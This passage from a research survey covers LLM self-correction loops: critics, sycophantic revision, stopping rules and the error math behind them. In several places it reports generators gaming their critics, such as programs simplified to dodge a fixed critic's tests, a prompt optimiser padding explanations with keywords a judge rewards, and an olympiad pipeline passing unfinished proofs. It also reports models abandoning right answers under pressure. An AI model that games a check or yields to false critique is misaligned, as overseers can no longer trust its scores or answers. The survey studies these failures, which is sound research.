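The next table shows the share of right answers abandoned after one such critique. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to.

| Generator | ARC-Challenge, scholarly | GPQA, scholarly | WinoGrande, scholarly | WinoGrande, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
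| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 55% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% | 66% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 58% | 63% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 27% | 10% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 15% | 7% | 21% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, abandoned far fewer right answers than the others. Ming and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two styles across all the models, but the conversational style did more damage to the reasoning models on every benchmark they tested. A model that reasons at length may be better at dismissing an invented study than at resisting a vague request to reconsider.

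Stronger critics were also more persuasive. When GPT-4.1 attacked Qwen2.5's answers in the scholarly style, the share that Qwen abandoned rose from 30% to 40% on ARC-Challenge and from 52% to 74% on WinoGrande. But even template messages that only expressed doubt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 96.5% to 76.0%.

In another setting, the critic attacked every answer, right or wrong. On GPQA, these conversational attacks lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 70.0% to 64.0%, even though o3-mini repaired about half of its wrong answers. Gemma repaired only about a quarter of its wrong answers and abandoned 39% of its right ones, but its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 36.7% because it had more wrong answers to repair. GPQA is multiple-choice, so some of these repairs are also lucky guesses.

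The most damaging critiques quoted real web pages. Ming and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search the web for support for a wrong answer to each question, and kept the 1,282 questions for which three separate searches all found some. Most of the stronger models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, lost more than half of their accuracy after one critique, with o4-mini the main exception. So o3-mini, which had mostly kept its correct answers when critiques cited invented studies, often changed them when critiques quoted real pages.

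Some of these changes were more reasonable than they look. One question was which product can use petroleum as a raw material, and the expected answer was plastic bottles. The critic argued for aluminium cans, citing a refinery that turns crude oil into a material used in smelting aluminium. A careful reader might conclude that the question is ambiguous. But when Ming and colleagues explicitly allowed the models to give more than one answer, the models acknowledged ambiguity in only 8% to 15% of cases under this kind of attack.

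Repeated criticism also made the weaker models unstable. Over four rounds in which the critic always objected, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often switched from a right answer to a wrong one and back, while o4-mini was much steadier. A loop with a fixed number of rounds could therefore return a right or wrong answer depending on which round it stopped on.

All five models date from before May 2025, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models for chemistry problems abandoned 22–32% of their right answers when told they were wrong, and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, criticism lowers accuracy whenever more than about a fifth of the first answers are right. The models had access to their earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, which probably made the answers harder to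 defend.

### Ignoring good advice

Generators can fail to act on valid criticism as well as give in to misleading criticism. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested agents that made decisions in Reddit and shopping tasks and then received user appeals. The agents often reversed correct decisions after deceptive appeals, but they rarely corrected wrong ones fully when the user supplied valid evidence.

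*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generators correct their mistakes when given nearly ideal feedback. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critiques after seeing the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if a critique revealed it. The generator had up to ten attempts at each problem. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the loop couldn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

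One study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of problems. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. It stayed below the estimated accuracy of a model that used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15–25% below that estimate on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the causes of Claude's remaining errors on four of the problem sets. Across the four sets, 62.8% to 100% of these errors occurred because Claude failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. The highest percentages probably come from a handful of problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30.

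Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", a term that covers both disregarding advice and trying to follow it but failing. No model got above 20% on an unfamiliar form of multiplication, which suggests that the models sometimes lacked the necessary skill. The researchers found no clear link between feedback resistance and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

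Better feedback helped Llama 4 Maverick on AIME, where it reached 73.3% with detailed critiques, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed also raised accuracy, though still not to the target. That second gain may have little to do with using advice, since ruling out wrong answers makes a lucky guess more likely.

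Later work is more encouraging about how much feedback models can use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised responses that contained planted faults. A large model fixed the fault in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed it in 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. The small model gained more from feedback because it rarely noticed the faults on its own.

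A revision can follow the critique and still be wrong. In *Seq@K* (2026), annotators checked whether each new attempt satisfied the critique of the previous one. Many attempts that addressed every point were still wrong because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. A count of the four outcomes would record these as "wrong left wrong", even though the generator had followed the critique.

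### What makes generators respond better?

A reliable verdict prevents much of the damage. In tests reported in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models received only a verdict of right or wrong on each first answer and could then revise it. They kept 97–99.9% of their right answers, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with self-review. But most of them fixed fewer wrong answers than one would expect if detecting errors had been their only problem. The verdicts in these tests were also always correct, while a real critic sometimes makes mistakes.

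Prompting for caution takes fewer resources but is less selective. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models that saw other models' answers abandoned a right answer 63.9% of the time when all the others were wrong. Asking them to reflect before revising cut this to 41.2%. But when all the others were right, reflection also cut the rate of useful corrections from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by a little over a third, so reflection made the models revise less often without making them more selective about when to revise.

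Generators can also learn to use feedback. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations about mathematics problems. A teacher model that had the correct solution gave hints after each wrong attempt, and the generator earned a reward if it reached the right answer within a limited number of turns.

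Before this training, the model could ignore specific feedback. On one differential equation, the teacher identified the term that the answer had failed to cancel and suggested how to correct it, but the model repeated its answer word for word. After training, it worked through the hints and solved the problem on its third attempt.

Trained this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems. It also became better at using hints in subjects it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 56% on linguistic puzzles and from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts made almost no difference to either score. These results agree with Wu and Raghunathan's finding that training a generator inside the loop helps it revise.

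The weakness of this method is that the generator never practised defending a right answer against a bad critique, because the teacher gave feedback only on wrong answers and always had the correct solution. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with someone even when they are wrong. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about models trained to follow critiques.

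Xu and colleagues' method, ReCrit, rewards a model for keeping right answers as well as for repairing wrong ones. They built it up in stages with Qwen3.5-9B and measured repairs and damage separately. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over three science benchmarks.

| Training | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
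| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.54 | 3.33 | 4.21 |
| Adjusted reward weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 5.10 |
| More weight on the revision stage | 8.11 | 1.68 | 6.43 |
| A separate model to settle the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 8.97 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answer more often, but the extra repairs and damage nearly cancelled out. Separate rewards more than doubled the repairs with a small increase in damage over the untrained model, and the next two changes brought damage below its original level. The model in the last row was meant to put the final answer in a consistent form, but its large effect on both repairs and damage suggests that it also revised the answers themselves.

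Xu and colleagues found that a mild penalty for failing to fix a wrong answer encouraged useful repairs, while a stronger penalty led to fewer repairs and more spoiled correct answers. Their template feedback also gave the model no practice at telling sound critiques from false ones.

Another approach is to keep all the drafts and return their most common answer. In the 2024 study of mathematics critics, this generally worked better than returning the final revision, which had sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It protects a right answer that appears in several drafts, but not one that the generator found once and then abandoned.

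Starting again can also work better than editing a draft. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) tests a method that writes a new answer whenever a verifier model rejects the old one. The method repaired 38.63% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.48% of right ones, while repeated self-refinement repaired only about 9% and spoiled 13.95%. At these rates, regeneration raises overall accuracy when fewer than about 90% of the initial answers are right, compared with about 39% for self-refinement. But regeneration also used stored reflections, so an unknown part of its advantage came from this extra guidance.

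## Why can scores rise while the answers stay wrong?

In a refinement loop, the generator revises its answer until the critic flags no more errors. This can happen because the answer has become right, or because it is now wrong in a way the critic doesn't detect. The critic's score rises in both cases, so a rising score can't distinguish between them.

The risk of scores rising while answers stay wrong is greatest on problems the generator can't solve, because any answer that passes must contain an error the critic missed. Drawing new answers until one passes also selects for such errors, as does training a generator to score well with a critic. Some of the more successful remedies have a model work on part of the problem without seeing the answer under review.

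### Where the accepted errors come from

Suppose a hypothetical loop starts with 100 wrong answers, all of which the critic rejects. In each round, the generator revises the rejected answers. The critic then accepts 10% of them that are now right and 15% that are still wrong, but in ways it misses. It detects faults in the remaining 75%, which the generator revises again in the next round.

| Rounds | Accepted | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong |
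|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 30.5 | 45.8 |
| 20 | 99.7 | 39.9 | 59.8 |

The acceptance rate approaches 100%, but accuracy approaches only 40%. That limit depends on the ratio of correct to wrong answers accepted, 10 to 15, so extra rounds bring accuracy closer to 40% without raising the limit. If the generator can't solve the problem at all, every accepted answer is wrong.

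A generator can raise its score without correcting its answer, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the critic objects to a false inequality, the generator might replace it with a remark that the result follows from a standard argument. This removes what the critic objected to but doesn't improve the proof.

### An olympiad system that passed its own failed proofs

The best-known case involves the system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025). It uses one general model as both generator and critic, with different prompts. The generator writes a proof and tries to improve it. The critic then checks the proof step by step and lists any errors and gaps, which the generator tries to fix. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

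It did very well on some contests. With each of three models, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, an independent evaluator, ran it on a 2025 contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the same model alone. Huang and Yang observed that the critic seldom missed serious errors and expected a few more checks to catch any it did miss, but they didn't measure this.

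Luong and colleagues then ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 problems in the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. The system made up to 100 runs at each problem, with up to 30 rounds of checking and fixing per run, and stopped once a run produced a proof that passed five checks. It found no such proof for two problems, so it must have accepted one for each of the other 28. Human experts gave its work 24.8% of the available marks.

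Each problem is worth seven marks, so 24.8% is 52 marks out of 210, enough for at most seven complete solutions. At least 21 of the 28 accepted proofs were therefore wrong or incomplete.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as its central example of a "cognitive well", in which refinement settles on a wrong solution that both the generator and the critic consider basically correct. According to the paper, the 28 proofs received perfect marks in five separate calls, although most were completely wrong.

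The number of runs helps explain how five checks could fail so often. If each run on a hard problem has a 2% chance of ending with a false acceptance, the chance of at least one in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. So even if the critic caught nearly every bad proof, as Huang and Yang believed, the system would still return a bad proof for most of the problems it couldn't solve.

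### The loophole in the prompts

Dang and colleagues traced the false acceptances to a loophole in the critic's prompt. Under its own prompt, the generator must not fake a complete solution. If it can't find one, it should present only significant partial results that it can prove rigorously. The critic must check every step and classify any problems as either errors that break the argument or steps without enough justification. A proof that soundly answers only half the question has neither kind of problem, so the critic can accept it.

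When Dang and colleagues ran the system themselves, one accepted proof contained the words "I have not found a complete solution." It had passed five checks in a row.

This case is a little less alarming than it first sounds, because the proof wasn't a clever fake, and a prompt that also required checking whether it answered the whole question would probably have stopped it. It isn't clear how many of the 28 proofs were like this. Dang and colleagues could do only a few runs and analysed one, in which an automatic grader found just that one false acceptance. They warn that this grader doesn't reveal all the failures that Luong and colleagues saw. The expert marks are good evidence that five passes can mean very little on hard problems, but the cause of each failure is less certain.

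### Testing a lemma away from its proof

Closing the loophole wouldn't help with proofs that depend on a plausible but false lemma. Dang and colleagues therefore built a system that takes doubtful claims out of the proof:

1. The generator writes four solutions and a separate copy of the model grades them. The system accepts a solution only if it gets full marks in three independent gradings.
2. If none does, the model extracts claims that the best attempts rely on but haven't established. It writes each claim, and its negation, as a problem that makes sense on its own.
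3. Fresh copies of the model try to prove the claim and the negation without seeing the original proof.
4. Proved results go into a shared list for the next set of attempts. One generator doesn't get the list, so that at least one attempt starts from scratch.

The false lemma from the section on missed errors shows why this can work. The lemma was that you can always split a tree-shaped network into two parts of similar size by removing one connection. A critic might accept the lemma halfway through a long proof that depends on it. A fresh model trying to prove the negation needs only one counterexample, such as a star-shaped network. The generators then receive this disproof as a reason to abandon the original approach.

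Trying to prove both a claim and its negation also exposes some of the critic's mistakes. The two can't both be true, so if the critic gives full marks to proofs of both, at least one of those proofs must be wrong. The system then treats the claim as unresolved. This check needs no reference solution, but it can't catch a false proof when the attempt to prove the opposite fails.

Extracted claims can also help with the mathematics. In one geometry problem, the system identified and proved that three particular points lie on the same line. Several lines in the original problem were therefore the same line, which made the rest of the proof much simpler.

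### How much did the remedy help?

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems, at about $9 per problem. Dang and colleagues estimate that Huang and Yang's earlier system cost about $372 per problem. Some of the new system's success comes from the newer model, since it scored 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Luong and colleagues had used for Huang and Yang's system. An automatic grader gave both scores, but experts also gave the new system more than double the marks of Huang and Yang's when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

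They also removed the lemma step and let the rest of the system use up to about 2.1 million tokens on each problem, as much as the full system had used on its hardest one. The score fell from 55% to 34.3%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Across ten runs of the full system with a different model, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was 49.1% to 56.1%, which implies that single runs typically varied by about five points.

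The lemma step can expose errors and give the generator results to build on, but the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. Both appear in one problem. Without the step, the critic gave a completely wrong proof 6 marks out of 7, and the system never improved on it. With the step, the system made no progress for the first 60% of its run, then accumulated enough proved claims to reach a perfect solution. Dang and colleagues chose this example from problems that the full system had solved, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

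### Why the best grader may be a poor stopping signal

Dang and colleagues tested two versions of their system's critic on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench: the original, and one that could also see three attempts at the same problem. They compared both with Luong and colleagues' automatic grader, which had a reference solution. In this table, accepting an answer means giving it 6 or 7 marks, and the last column shows how often the grader and a human chose the same category out of four.

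| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Same category as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues' critic | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Same critic with three attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Grader with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The first critic agreed with humans least often, yet the system solved more problems with it than with the second. A false acceptance can end the search, while a false rejection leads to another round. Because the system keeps its earlier solutions, it can still return a right answer that the critic rejected.

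The difference matters most when right answers are rare. If 20% of answers are right, these error rates mean that 52% of the answers accepted by the first critic are right, compared with 43% for the grader with a reference solution. (A simpler loop that overwrites its previous answer has more to lose from strictness.)

Dang and colleagues also argue against using a critic's marks to measure progress, because a critic that can't solve the problem can't tell how much work remains. A good new idea may receive a lower mark because it reveals difficulties that the previous attempt never reached. Their system uses marks mainly to recognise a perfect score and break ties. It also limits feedback to a short list of mistakes and some simpler practice questions, which gives the generator less chance to tailor its answer to the critic.

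### Precision and coverage

Training the critic can also reduce score inflation. Wu and Raghunathan measured this for self-trained verification, in which a critic learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. With an untrained critic, scores rose over successive rounds while accuracy stalled.

The critics were compared on two measures. Coverage is the share of answers that the critic has accepted by a given round, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. A critic can get full coverage by accepting everything, or high precision by accepting only a few very safe answers, so a fair comparison measures precision at equal coverage.

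On that comparison, the trained critic's precision was about three to five times the untrained critic's. If each critic had accepted 60 answers, and 6 of those the untrained critic accepted were right, then about 18 to 30 of those the trained critic accepted would be right.

The trained critic may still have accepted many wrong answers. With the original Qwen3-8B generator, its loop ended with correct answers to only about 16% of the Hard and Hardest mathematics problems combined. If the critic had accepted answers to half of these problems, at most a third of those answers could have been correct.

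Precision also increased with coverage for the trained critic, but not for the untrained one. This may be because answers with errors the trained critic can't detect tend to pass the first check, while the answers it accepts later include more real repairs. Further rounds don't improve precision in this way for an untrained critic that can't recognise a repair.

### Drawing more answers instead of revising

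Scores can be inflated even when the generator never sees a critique, as in best-of-N selection. The more answers the generator writes, the more likely the critic is to overrate at least one. A similar method, resampling, draws separate answers until one passes a check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested resampling on simple programming problems. They used each benchmark's original unit tests to accept answers and a much larger set of tests to check which were correct. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

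Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability s of being right and a probability w of being wrong but passing the tests. If the system keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that this answer is right is

s / (s + w).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. The same limit applied in the invented loop, where s was 10% and w was 15%. With s at 1% and w at 4%, almost any problem will eventually get a passing answer, but four out of five of those answers will be wrong.

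Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to produce wrong answers that passed. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their passing answers were right less often than GPT-4o's single answers.

The share of passing answers that were wrong also grew as the system made more attempts, even though each attempt was independent. This happened because easy problems get a right answer within a few tries, which leaves mostly hard problems, where false passes are more likely.

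They then gave each right answer a value of 1, each wrong answer a penalty of c, and no answer a value of 0. Returning an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). When the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the value of a right one, that threshold is 80%. With this penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computation was free.

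These experiments used older models and tests written by people. The tests did not reject right answers, as language-model critics sometimes do. But good writing can't help a wrong answer pass a unit test, so the results show that selection alone is enough to cause the problem. A generator that reads the critic's objections has another way to find the critic's weak points.

### Training a generator against a critic

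Training lets a generator learn a critic's weak points over thousands of answers and exploit them on new problems. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic that keeps learning can prevent this. The critic identifies one likely fault in each answer, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that will make a program fail. A separate validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed.

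The generator can earn its reward by producing work that has no faults or only faults that the critic doesn't name. Wu and colleagues compared a critic that trained alongside the generator with one that stayed fixed. On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over a few rounds. Its tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them by simplifying or shortening its programs without fixing the bugs. The share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

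The effect on the finished programs was small. Before training, the generator solved 91.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It solved 92.1% after training with the fixed critic and 93.3% after training with the other critic, a difference of two problems out of 164. The fall in the fixed critic's detection rate is better evidence than this difference that the generator had learned to get past it.

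The biography results show that a model can score well even when its biographies lose content. The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

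The fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, partly because the generator wrote less. With the other critic, the biographies contained nearly four more correct facts and about one more error, a tradeoff that the score alone doesn't show. Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors could reasonably prefer the fixed critic.

A learning critic still needs a reliable validator to check the errors it reports. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random labels, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below where it had started. Without a reliable check, the critic and the model it reviews can adapt to each other while the answers get no better.

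A system can also exploit a critic without retraining the generator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimiser made the model open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. Scores rose although the passage added nothing. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

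*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of a judge's known flaws a generator will learn to exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training starts.

Using a stronger critic or several critics may not stop scores from rising while the answers stay wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies generators that learn from judges with no reference answers, and finds that the judges reward plausible answers whether or not they are correct. The problem persisted with stronger judges, groups of judges and prompts telling the judge to recompute the answer. But the rate of false acceptances fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before scoring the generator's.

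Like the fresh attempts to prove a lemma, this makes the judge do some of the work before a plausible answer can influence it. The method suits problems with short answers that are easy to compare. But a judge that can't solve the problem may commit to a wrong answer and reject a right one.

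## When is another round worth running?

Another round is worth running if the revision is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. That depends on how likely the answer is to be right already. An answer the critic accepts is more likely to be right, but on a hard question it may still not be likely enough to justify stopping.

Stopping at the first answer the critic accepts makes sense if the generator usually gets the question right. If the generator usually gets it wrong, most of the accepted answers may still be wrong. Reviewing the same answer again helps less than one might expect, because a critic that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again.

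### What a verdict is worth

The decision depends on p, the chance that the answer is right before the critic reviews it, and on the rates of false acceptance (a), false rejection (b), repair (r) and damage (d).

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

For a rejected answer, it is pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)). The table shows the results of both formulas for a critic that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

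| Chance of being right before review | After acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (easy question) | 95% | 33% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 10% (hard question) | 33% | 1% |

An accepted answer to the hard question and a rejected answer to the easy one are equally likely to be right, but a rule based only on the verdict would return the accepted answer and revise the rejected one.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that an acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − b)/a, whatever they were before. For this critic, that factor is 4.5. A rejection divides the odds by (1 − a)/b, which is 8 here.

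Some real critics provide much weaker evidence. On the difficult university proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.8's error rates imply that its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by only about 1.6, which would raise a 10% chance to 15%. GPT-5.5's acceptance multiplies the odds by about 3. Claude's rejection is much more informative than its acceptance because it divides the odds by about 10. GPT-5.5's rejection divides them by about 3.5.

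### When a revision helps

Let q be the chance that the answer is right after the verdict. The break-even rule for a whole set of answers also works for a single answer, so the expected gain from a revision is

(1 − q)r − qd,

which is positive only while q is below r/(r + d). Here r and d cover only answers that the generator actually revises.

Xie and colleagues give two illustrative cases in their paper on CTRL. With strong critiques, each revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, so accuracy approaches 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, over repeated rounds. With weak critiques, each revision corrects 15% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones, so accuracy approaches 33%.

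Suppose the critic accepts an answer to the hard question, and the answer then has a 33% chance of being right. With strong critiques, another revision would raise that chance to 50%. If the critic accepted the revision too, the chance would be 82%, which is above the limit, so the loop should stop. Stopping at the first acceptance would have returned an answer that was probably wrong. With weak critiques, the first accepted answer is already at the limit, and another revision would not improve it on average.

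On the easy question, an accepted answer has a 95% chance of being right. Revising it would lower that chance to 87%, even with strong critiques.

Xie and colleagues used these values in a simulation where 10% of first answers were right. A classifier judged every draft, and the system returned one that the classifier accepted. Strong critiques made up for poor judging because they improved the drafts themselves. Without useful critiques, the system only resamples, so it would return a right answer only 28% of the time even with their better classifier, which accepted 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

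### What if the generator always revises?

If the generator revises every answer in every round, accuracy after t rounds is

L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(p₀ − L), where L = r/(r + d).

Here p₀ is the starting accuracy. The limit for a useful revision is therefore also the accuracy that constant revision leads to. The next table shows this for the strong critiques.

| Rounds | Starting at 10% | Starting at 95% |
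|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 61.0% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 74.6% | 75.1% |

Both series approach 75%. A generator that starts at 95% loses 20 points to the same critiques that help a weaker one gain 65.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models. They asked each question again and showed the model its previous answer, without using a critic. The repair and damage rates from one round were good predictors of accuracy over five rounds. They also started Llama3-8B from sets of answers that were 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% correct, and accuracy always settled at the same value.

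In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual final accuracy for a 7B reasoning model on five mathematics benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 percentage points. Three predictions were almost exact, so the other two must have been off by about seven points on average.

A loop with a low limit can still be useful. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) ran several independent loops on each problem and took the most common final answer. That answer can be right even when damage is more likely than repair, because the right answers all agree while the wrong ones tend to differ from each other. With the weak critiques above, for example, a third of the loops would end on the right answer, and that could easily be more than the share ending on any one wrong answer. But the method only works when answers are easy to compare, and it fails if the loops tend to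 make the same mistake.

### Why first-round rates are a poor guide to later rounds

We can use Xie and colleagues' results to check the formula on a trained critic, CTRL. They report how many wrong answers Qwen2.5-Coder fixed and how many correct ones it broke after one review by CTRL, and we calculated the rates in this table from those counts. The rates include accepted answers, which the loop leaves unchanged, as well as revised ones.

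| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 7.9% | 30.5% | 77.8% |
| Repair rate | 5.1% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Damage rate | 10.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Limit, r/(r + d) | 32% | 68% | 86% |
| Predicted after five rounds | 22.0% | 42.1% | 81.7% |
| Actual after five rounds | 16.2% | 33.4% | 78.7% |

The limits correctly predict that revision will help on all three benchmarks, but the formula overestimates how much. On LiveCodeBench, nearly all the gain came in the first round.

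The loop stops when the critic accepts an answer, so a wrong answer that passes gets no further chance of repair. The easiest repairs also tend to come first. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a stopping rule based on similar rates. In one of the paper's test settings, the repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth.

The damage rate can matter more than the repair rate when most answers are already right. On MBPP+, GPT-4o's critiques led the generator to repair 17% of its wrong answers, compared with 11% for CTRL's. But they also led it to spoil 5% of its right answers, which puts the limit at 76%, just below the starting accuracy. Accuracy fell to 77.5% after one round and 74.6% after five.

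These rates can also be quite uncertain. The CodeContests percentages are consistent with 165 problems run five times, in which case the damage rate comes from about 7 spoiled answers out of 65. The true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 21%, which would put the limit between about 20% and 50%.

### Adding the cost of a round

Each round uses computation, so a small expected gain may not be worth paying for. Let c be the cost of a round as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Another round is then worthwhile only while q is below

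(r − c) / (r + d).

If a right answer is worth $2 and a round costs 10 cents, c is 0.05. With strong critiques, that cost lowers the limit from 75% to 62.5%, so the series that started at 10% would stop after four rounds, at about 67%. If c is larger than r, no round is worth running, because a revision can't gain more than r even when the answer is certainly wrong.

This rule assumes that each revision replaces the previous answer. Keeping the old version can make further rounds worthwhile above the limit. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. With strong critiques, revising it would lower this to 78%. But if the system goes back to the old answer whenever the critic from the first table rejects the new one, its final answer is right about 84% of the time. (This assumes that the critic's verdict on the new version depends only on whether that version is right.)

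### What repeated reviews add

Another way to use more computation is to review the same answer again before deciding whether to revise it. If the critic's errors are independent, three acceptances in a row on the hard question raise the chance that the answer is right from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%.

Now suppose the critic never detects the flaw in 5% of wrong answers. It accepts the other wrong answers less often, so its overall false acceptance rate is still 20%. The table shows how likely an answer to the hard question is to be right if it passes.

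| Number of reviews | All accept, independent errors | All accept, 5% blind spot | Majority accepts, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 91% | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 57% | 58% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 68% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% | Approaches 69% |

If a critic has a blind spot, requiring every review to accept an answer eventually makes results worse, because few right answers pass a long series of reviews, while wrong answers in the blind spot always pass.

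A majority vote avoids this problem, because a right answer almost always wins a large vote. But so does every wrong answer in the blind spot. If s is the blind spot's share of wrong answers, the chance that a passing answer is right can't rise above

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

With p at 10% and s at 5%, the ceiling is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives the same ceiling for the case where the critic never rejects a right answer and an answer must pass every review.

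Han also shows that reviews can lose much of their value even when the critic has no complete blind spot. This can happen if some wrong answers are harder to catch than others, because those are the ones that survive the early reviews. In one example, half of the answers are right, the critic accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. An answer accepted five times is then right 95.3% of the time. Treating the reviews as independent would give 99.8%, understating the chance of an error by a factor of 20.

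These results come from theory and simulated data. To measure the correlation for a real critic, Han suggests collecting wrong answers from its own generator and having the critic review each one at least twice. Two reviews per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding the ceiling takes many more. In the simulations, five reviews per answer were barely enough to distinguish a critic with a ceiling of 91% from one with no ceiling, but 50 were enough.

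Other studies have found shared errors in real models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models unanimously gave the wrong answer to 6 of 198 problems. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, and in each, the models relied on the same convention or shortcut. In one physics problem, for example, all four linked an absorption line to the well-known 21 cm line of hydrogen, which led them to the wrong answer.

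Han recommends using a different model family or a different source of evidence instead of adding more reviews of the same kind. Switching providers may not be enough, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Running the code or looking up a source seems more likely to expose an error that several language models share.

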